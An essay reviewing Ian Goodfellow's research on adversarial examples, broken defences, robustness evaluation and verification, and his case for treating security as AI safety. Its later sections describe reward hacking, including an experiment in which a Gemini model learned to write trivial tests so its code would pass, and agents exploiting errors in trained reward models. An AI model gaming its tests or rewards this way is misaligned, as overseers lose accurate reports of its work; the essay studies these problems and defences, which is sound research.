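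At ε = 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 8 brightness levels, the accuracy of a network using thermometer encoding alone fell from 50 per cent to 0. With adversarial training as well, accuracy fell from 80 to 30 per cent. Mądry's adversarial training without the encoding held at 47 per cent, so the encoding had made the network easier to attack. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training against a weak attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

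This is weak evidence against the linear explanation, because the encoding may not remove much linearity. A network that gives every digit in the row the same weight gets back the original pixel value, rounded down to a whole level.

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. Some of these defences added randomness, which the attackers overcame by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The two that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training.

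### Adversarial logit pairing

Mądry's method had not worked on ImageNet until Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) got it to train there in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They then added a loss term that penalises any difference between a network's logits for a clean image and those for its adversarial version. Logits are the scores a network computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. The added term trains the network to treat the two images as alike, as well as to give them the same label. At ε = 16 they reported white-box accuracy of 27.9 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for their version of Mądry's training alone and 1.5 per cent for the best earlier defence. Attacks transferred from one of their own networks also reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained model from 66.6 to 47.1 per cent.

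Four months later Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.6 per cent. When they chose the wrong label in advance, the model gave that label 98.6 per cent of the time. They used existing techniques but ran their attacks for up to a thousand steps, whereas Kannan and colleagues had used up to ten. Logit pairing had made the loss around each image bumpier, so the attack took longer to succeed.

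Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested the method in several settings in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018). They concluded that it may add some robustness, especially alongside adversarial training, but much less than the original paper had claimed. Two variants from the original paper that need less computation only made adversarial examples harder to find.

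The failure also undid a calculation Goodfellow had used when he disagreed with Gilmer and colleagues. Defences usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, so he proposed choosing a model according to how often attackers will be present. In his worked example, logit pairing was better than an undefended network if attacks made up at least 7.1 per cent of the inputs. The method is sensible, but the 7.1 per cent figure was based on a ten-step attack. Under the longer attack, the released model was about as easy to fool as an undefended one, so it offered little benefit to justify the lost accuracy.

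### How to evaluate a defence

These mistakes showed up in test results. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger ε doesn't help the attacker, or attacks fail even when ε has no limit. Each of these is impossible if the attacks are working properly, because an attacker with more power can always imitate one with less. Thermometer encoding's own published results showed one of the signs, with accuracy of about 80 per cent against the white-box attack but 67 per cent against examples transferred from another model.

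They also asked researchers to state a precise threat model, release their code and trained models, and try an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Kannan and colleagues had released both code and models, which is why the flaw was found within months.

Researchers who had broken defences and researchers who had built them wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* together (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). They included Athalye and Carlini, two of the three people who had broken thermometer encoding, as well as Goodfellow, Kurakin, Papernot and Mądry. They observed that few defences had withstood adaptive attacks and that others had quickly shown most published defences to be wrong, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluation. The paper reviews accepted practice and suggests new tests, both for reviewers and for people building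 defences. The group invited corrections through a public repository and left the list of authors open.

Goodfellow had been trying to make comparisons fairer for some time. He and Papernot created CleverHans, a free library for measuring how vulnerable a model is to adversarial examples. The report on it, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), has 26 authors, including Carlini. Researchers who use a shared library avoid the risk of writing faulty attacks themselves, but they still have to decide how long to run the library's attacks. Kannan and colleagues used CleverHans for the attacks that logit pairing appeared to survive.

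### Testing and verification

In February 2017, before most of these failures, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) used adversarial examples in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* to explain why attacking seems easier. An attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. In June, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, they traced the weakness of existing defences to a lack of verification. Testing means running a system under chosen conditions and observing what it does, while verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a defined set.

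An attack can only put an upper bound on a model's robustness. Logit pairing's 27.9 per cent was such a bound, and a longer attack lowered it to 0.6 per cent. A proof can establish a lower bound, which no number of failed attacks can do. Results over the next two years supported this argument, but they also suggested that good testing can produce claims that last, even though it can't guarantee them. Mądry's adversarial training had no proof behind it, yet its claims survived determined attempts to break them.

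Computing a network's robustness exactly is NP-hard, so no practical method is likely to do it for every large network. Researchers instead try to prove robustness with a convex relaxation, which replaces the set of outputs that a network could produce within ε with a larger but simpler set. If nothing in the larger set leads to a wrong label, the image is safe from any perturbation within ε. If something does, the check is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output. In 2018 Kannan and colleagues noted that certified defences guaranteed much less robustness than adversarial training appeared to achieve.

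Goodfellow later co-wrote a paper on this problem, *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020). The common relaxations, based on linear programming, worked well only for networks specially trained to be easy to verify. Tighter ones based on semidefinite programming worked for other networks too, but needed too much time and memory for all but small ones. The paper introduced a semidefinite programming algorithm whose memory use grows only in proportion to the number of units in the network. The share of test images that the network labelled correctly, with a proof that no permitted perturbation would change the label, rose from 1 to 88 per cent for a network trained on MNIST and from 6 to 40 per cent for one trained on CIFAR-10. The networks themselves had not changed, so the gains came from proving robustness that the older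 method had failed to prove.

No later attack can break these guarantees, but they cover only the inputs that someone has specified. A proof about small changes to each pixel would not protect a digit with a line drawn across it. Verification therefore addresses the concern that tests miss attacks, but not the objection by Gilmer and colleagues that researchers had specified the wrong attacks.

### Models that keep changing

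Goodfellow addressed a different weakness in *A Research Agenda* (2019), which he wrote alone. An attacker who finds one input that a model gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. If a filter is 99 per cent accurate, the attacker can try ordinary images until one gets through, then send that image a thousand times, and the filter will be wrong every time. A certificate of robustness to small perturbations doesn't help, because the filter misclassifies the image even when it is unperturbed.

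Goodfellow argued that any fixed model is a "sitting duck" for such an attacker, even if it includes some randomness. He wanted models whose decisions keep changing while they are in use, so that an input that fooled a model once might not fool it again. He expected these models would also need to refuse uncertain cases, keep learning from new examples and limit who can query them.

This builds on the point he made against his coauthors a year earlier, that repeatable errors are worse than rare ones. But it is a call for research, and he admitted he had no complete solution in mind. It is also in tension with his earlier case for verification, because a proof applies to one set of weights, and a model that keeps changing would need a new proof each time.

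### Where robustness stands now

The small-perturbation problem remains unsolved for images, more than a decade after Goodfellow and his coauthors chose it for its simplicity. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) describes progress on it as slow and often held back by evaluations that lack rigour. It mainly argues that the shift to large language models has made matters worse, because the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

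A successful attack is easier to define for an image classifier than for a language model. With an image classifier, a program can check whether every pixel stayed within ε of its original value and whether the label changed. A language model has no fixed list of labels and no single task to secure. An attacker can write any text, and deciding whether the reply counts as a failure often takes human judgement. Engstrom and colleagues could correct the figure for logit pairing just by running a standard attack for longer, because everyone agreed on what counted as a success. Researchers who test a language model's defences have to decide that first, and if two groups decide differently, their results can't be compared.

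## Why he counted security as part of AI safety

In February 2017, Goodfellow and five co-authors argued in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* that studying adversarial examples was a way to start on the much harder problem of making advanced AI behave as its designers intend. They presented this as OpenAI's position, so it is only partly a statement of his own view.

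### The argument from simple failures

The hard problem, as they described it, is how to ensure that a reinforcement learning agent far more intelligent than people will do what its designers meant. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In 2017, no agent that intelligent was available to study.

Even simple models, both classifiers and game-playing agents, already behaved in ways their designers did not intend, and nobody could yet fix this. Only adversarial training and defensive distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's probabilities, had given significant protection. Both failed once the attacker used more computing power. OpenAI therefore concluded that adversarial examples were a concrete safety problem that researchers could tackle in the short term, and that they were hard enough to need serious effort.

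Huang, Papernot, Goodfellow and two colleagues provided the evidence about game-playing agents in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). They used three learning algorithms to train networks to play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each network, called a policy, takes the last four screen images and gives a weight to each possible move. Because a screen has no correct label, they treated the policy's preferred move as correct and used the fast gradient sign method to steer the policy away from it.

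This attack often cut a policy's score by half or more with an ε of 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale. Attacks made for a separately trained policy did less damage but still lowered the score significantly in most games, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms.

A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the screen as an ordinary image file would erase it. The attack therefore assumes that the attacker can alter the pixel values after the computer has captured the screen, which is generous to the attacker. Another version of the attack changed a few pixels by a lot, and it did the most damage for the same total change. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one.

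This supports the first premise, but the failure is in perception. The policy still has the same goal, and it loses the point because it misjudges where the ball is.

The argument also needs a third premise, that learning to fix small failures will help with large ones. OpenAI did not defend this premise, and Goodfellow gave some reason to doubt it in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). He had hoped that a simple solution to the small-perturbation problem would also work on inputs that are harder to test. Instead, the best defences came from training directly against the measure used to score them, and they did not work outside its limits. If a defence against one kind of altered image doesn't carry over to another kind, it is hard to be confident that the lessons will carry over to superhuman agents.

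He had a more ordinary reason for starting early, which doesn't depend on this premise. In an interview with Andrew Ng, published as insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017), Goodfellow argued that security is very hard to add to a finished system, so researchers should build it in near the start. He described machine learning security as a new field. Older attacks trick a computer into running the wrong code or trusting a message from an impostor, while an adversarial example can work even when the code is correct and the sender is known.

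### Does there have to be an attacker?

Security researchers assume that somebody wants the system to fail, but most of the accidents that worry safety researchers involve no such person. If damaging inputs almost never turn up by chance, as the 2013 paper suggested, a system that nobody attacks might never receive one.

Goodfellow's 2018 lecture notes partly explain why he counted security as part of AI safety. Attackers deliberately choose inputs unlike the training data, but such inputs also occur in ordinary use. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, and a leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material". He counted the photograph as an adversarial example because he had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model, but a shopper could have taken the same picture without intending to fool it.

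This shows that models make mistakes on unusual inputs even without an attacker, but not that an attacker would exploit the same mistakes, or that a defence against one kind would prevent the other. His second idea, in which a computer search replaces the attacker, gives a better answer.

### The universal engineering machine

Goodfellow used this name in the slides for an October 2016 lecture at Berkeley, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, and again in a 2017 lecture for Stanford's course CS231n. Aman Chadha's notes on the Stanford lecture, *What are adversarial examples?* (2020), use car design as an example. An engineer trains a network to predict a car's speed from its blueprint, then holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the blueprint to raise the predicted speed. If this worked, the same method could also design better chairs, computer chips and drugs. The method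 is usually called model-based optimisation.

The calculation is nearly the same as an attack, with a blueprint in place of the pixels and the predicted speed in place of the loss. If f(x) is the true speed of design x and e(x) is the network's error, the search maximises

f(x) + e(x)

A search for the blueprint with the highest predicted speed can find a faster car or a blueprint whose speed the network overestimates. Suppose the network's errors have a standard deviation of 5 km/h, and an engineer tests it on 1,000 designs that would all reach 200 km/h. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction will be around 216 km/h, about 16 km/h too high. A gradient search can lead to a larger overestimate because it can move to blueprints unlike any in the training data, where the network's errors may be much larger.

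According to Chadha's notes, Goodfellow concluded that inputs from outside the training data are a bottleneck for model-based optimisation in general. He was interested in using it to make inventions. In 2018 he mentioned the idea only in passing, among the non-security reasons for studying adversarial examples.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues made the connection to reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a few months before the Berkeley lecture. Goodfellow was not an author. Designers may not be able to write down a reward for something as vague as a tidy room, so they may train a network to judge it. Amodei and colleagues warned that such a network could be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that an agent seeking high reward is in an adversarial relationship with its reward function. The agent can exploit the network's errors without any ill will, by being good at finding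 whatever scores highest.

The two ideas together answer the objection about attackers better than the apple example does. They imply that a reward model has to withstand strong optimisation even when everyone involved is honest, and that the danger grows as the agent gets better at searching. This makes robustness a safety problem for any system that learns from a trained judge. Chadha's notes do not record Goodfellow drawing this last conclusion himself.

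### A contest with no limit on the attacker

If the attacker is a search process, there is no reason to expect it to keep its changes to the input within a small limit, ε. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper by Goodfellow, Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Paul Christiano and two others, proposed a contest without that limit. Christiano worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

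The task was to tell a bird from a bicycle. Defenders would submit a classifier that could decline to answer, but it had to answer for at least 80 per cent of ordinary pictures. Attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed clearly showed a bird or a bicycle, and they would defeat the classifier if it made a single confident mistake.

The contest addressed the complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. It also replaced average accuracy with a standard closer to what people want from a safety-critical system. Several teams took part in a warm-up stage, which tested classifiers against a fixed set of attacks. The open stage, with prizes, does not appear to have begun, so the contest never showed whether a classifier could meet the standard even for two easily distinguished objects.

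### When the goal itself is wrong

A model that withstands every attack can still pursue the wrong goal, since even a reward model that nobody can fool may reward the wrong thing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *MONA* that reward hacking comes from a badly specified reward and can happen even when a system generalises perfectly. Goodfellow is one of the paper's seven authors, but he contributed only to early experiments and a pilot environment.

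The paper is mainly about reward hacking that takes several steps. An agent's early actions can spoil the evaluation of its later ones, and the plan may be too strange for a person to judge. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In *Transcript* (2017), an interview with Ariel Conn for the Future of Life Institute, Goodfellow had described AlphaGo as a sign that AI was moving beyond what people can tell a computer to do. Surprising moves are harmless in Go because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, an equally surprising plan might be a brilliant solution or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

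Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises the reward now plus the rewards expected later:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

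rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and another for code that passed. Under ordinary training, the reward for the code also affected how the model learned to write tests, so it learned to write correct but trivial ones, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code passed these tests but did badly on a better set it had never seen.

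Farquhar and colleagues gave the MONA model the same rewards but did not let the reward for the code influence how it learned to write tests. This model earned less reward in training but did better on the unseen tests. The setting is artificial, since they told the model to act as a bad programmer so it would have something to learn, but the comparison isolates the effect of the training rule well.

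MONA does not prevent one-step hacks. The model could still read the tests and write code that returns the ten expected answers. In a second experiment, on loan applications, the benefit also disappeared when approval depended on the result of letting a frozen model finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because it also keeps an agent from learning good strategies that people would not understand.

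A search can exploit a judge's weaknesses as an attacker would. MONA addresses this problem quite differently from adversarial training. It reduces the agent's incentive to look for those weaknesses but doesn't fix them.

### Where security and safety part

Goodfellow observed in 2018 that security had begun to need goals of its own beyond accuracy, such as making a model's mistakes harder for an attacker to find or repeat. Those goals do little to prevent accidents. Hiding mistakes might even make things worse, because testers would also have a harder time finding them before the model goes into use.

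Over the same period, Goodfellow's view of what adversarial examples reveal became more modest. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post from his first period at Google, he hoped that overcoming them would give algorithms a more accurate understanding of their tasks. The 2018 notes compare models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's body language. By 2019, when the podcaster Lex Fridman interviewed him, Goodfellow saw adversarial examples more as "a security liability" than as proof that something is uniquely wrong with machine learning compared with people. This weakens the 2017 argument a little, because adversarial examples mattered for safety partly as evidence that models learn something other than what their designers intended.

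In *AI Security*, Schneier (2026) divides the field into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI, and asks researchers to know which of these they are working on. He does not define the terms, but adversarial examples fit most naturally under security of AI, and an agent that pursues a harmful goal under security from AI. An agent that exploits its own reward model belongs in both groups, and Goodfellow's case for treating security as safety is strongest for this kind of agent.

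### Privacy and fake media

Goodfellow also used "security" for problems other than fooling a finished model. In slides from September 2017, he listed the attacks possible at each stage of machine learning (Goodfellow, 2017). An attacker can poison the training data, copy a model by sending it queries, or recover private records from what it has learned. In 2018 he cited a case in which researchers had extracted social security numbers from a language model.

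He helped develop two of the best-known methods for preventing such leaks. Both use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of a given result. Apart from a small allowance for failure, the probability can change by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is unrelated to the ε used for the size of a perturbation.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced DP-SGD, which caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise before every training step. It reached 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST at ε = 8. This is a weak guarantee, since including one example could change the probability of a given result by a factor of nearly 3,000. In the same year, Papernot, Abadi, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data, then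 trains a "student" model on their noisy votes on public examples. The student reached 98 per cent on MNIST at an ε of about 2, which lowers the factor to roughly 8, but the method needs suitable public data.

Fake media concerned him for a more personal reason, because GANs had helped make it convincing. He told Fridman in 2019 that he worried less about the next twenty years than about the next few, which he expected to bring "a kind of bumpy cultural transition". He thought people would eventually stop assuming a video was real just because they had seen it.

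He was sceptical of software that tries to spot fakes from their pixels, because someone will eventually fool the detector, and a fake that has passed inspection is more believable than one nobody has checked. He preferred to have phones sign their photographs cryptographically. A signature would show that someone with access to the phone's secret key had signed the image, though he accepted that a state agency might steal the key. Signing also wouldn't stop anyone from using a phone to photograph a fake on a screen. In November 2025 he told Bauman that AI fakes could now be really hard to tell from real images.

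### What he has said about advanced AI

Goodfellow has said much less in public about advanced AI than about attacks on existing models. In the 2017 interview, he told Ng that people entering the field could choose to work on fairness, or on making sure that AI benefits everyone and does not cause social upheaval and job losses. (insideHPC attributes this passage to Ng, but it is part of Goodfellow's answer.) He did not mention the possibility of people losing control of AI.

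In a 2019 conversation with Fridman about human-level AI, Goodfellow called resistance to adversarial examples one of the most important problems that researchers could solve. He worried most about how people would use advanced AI in twenty years' time, in areas nobody had yet thought of. Whatever the use, he said, the owner would want to be sure that other people couldn't make the system do what they wanted just by showing it an odd pattern. He did not discuss the threat of an AI acting against everyone.

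Four years later, in May 2023, he endorsed a broader concern by signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His signature shows that he took the risk seriously, but not how likely he thought it was or how he thought it might come about. The 2025 MONA paper describes one route, in which AI systems outgrow people's ability to notice their failures, but this is the shared view of its seven authors, including Goodfellow. He does not appear to have published a fuller account of his own views on catastrophic risk since 2022.
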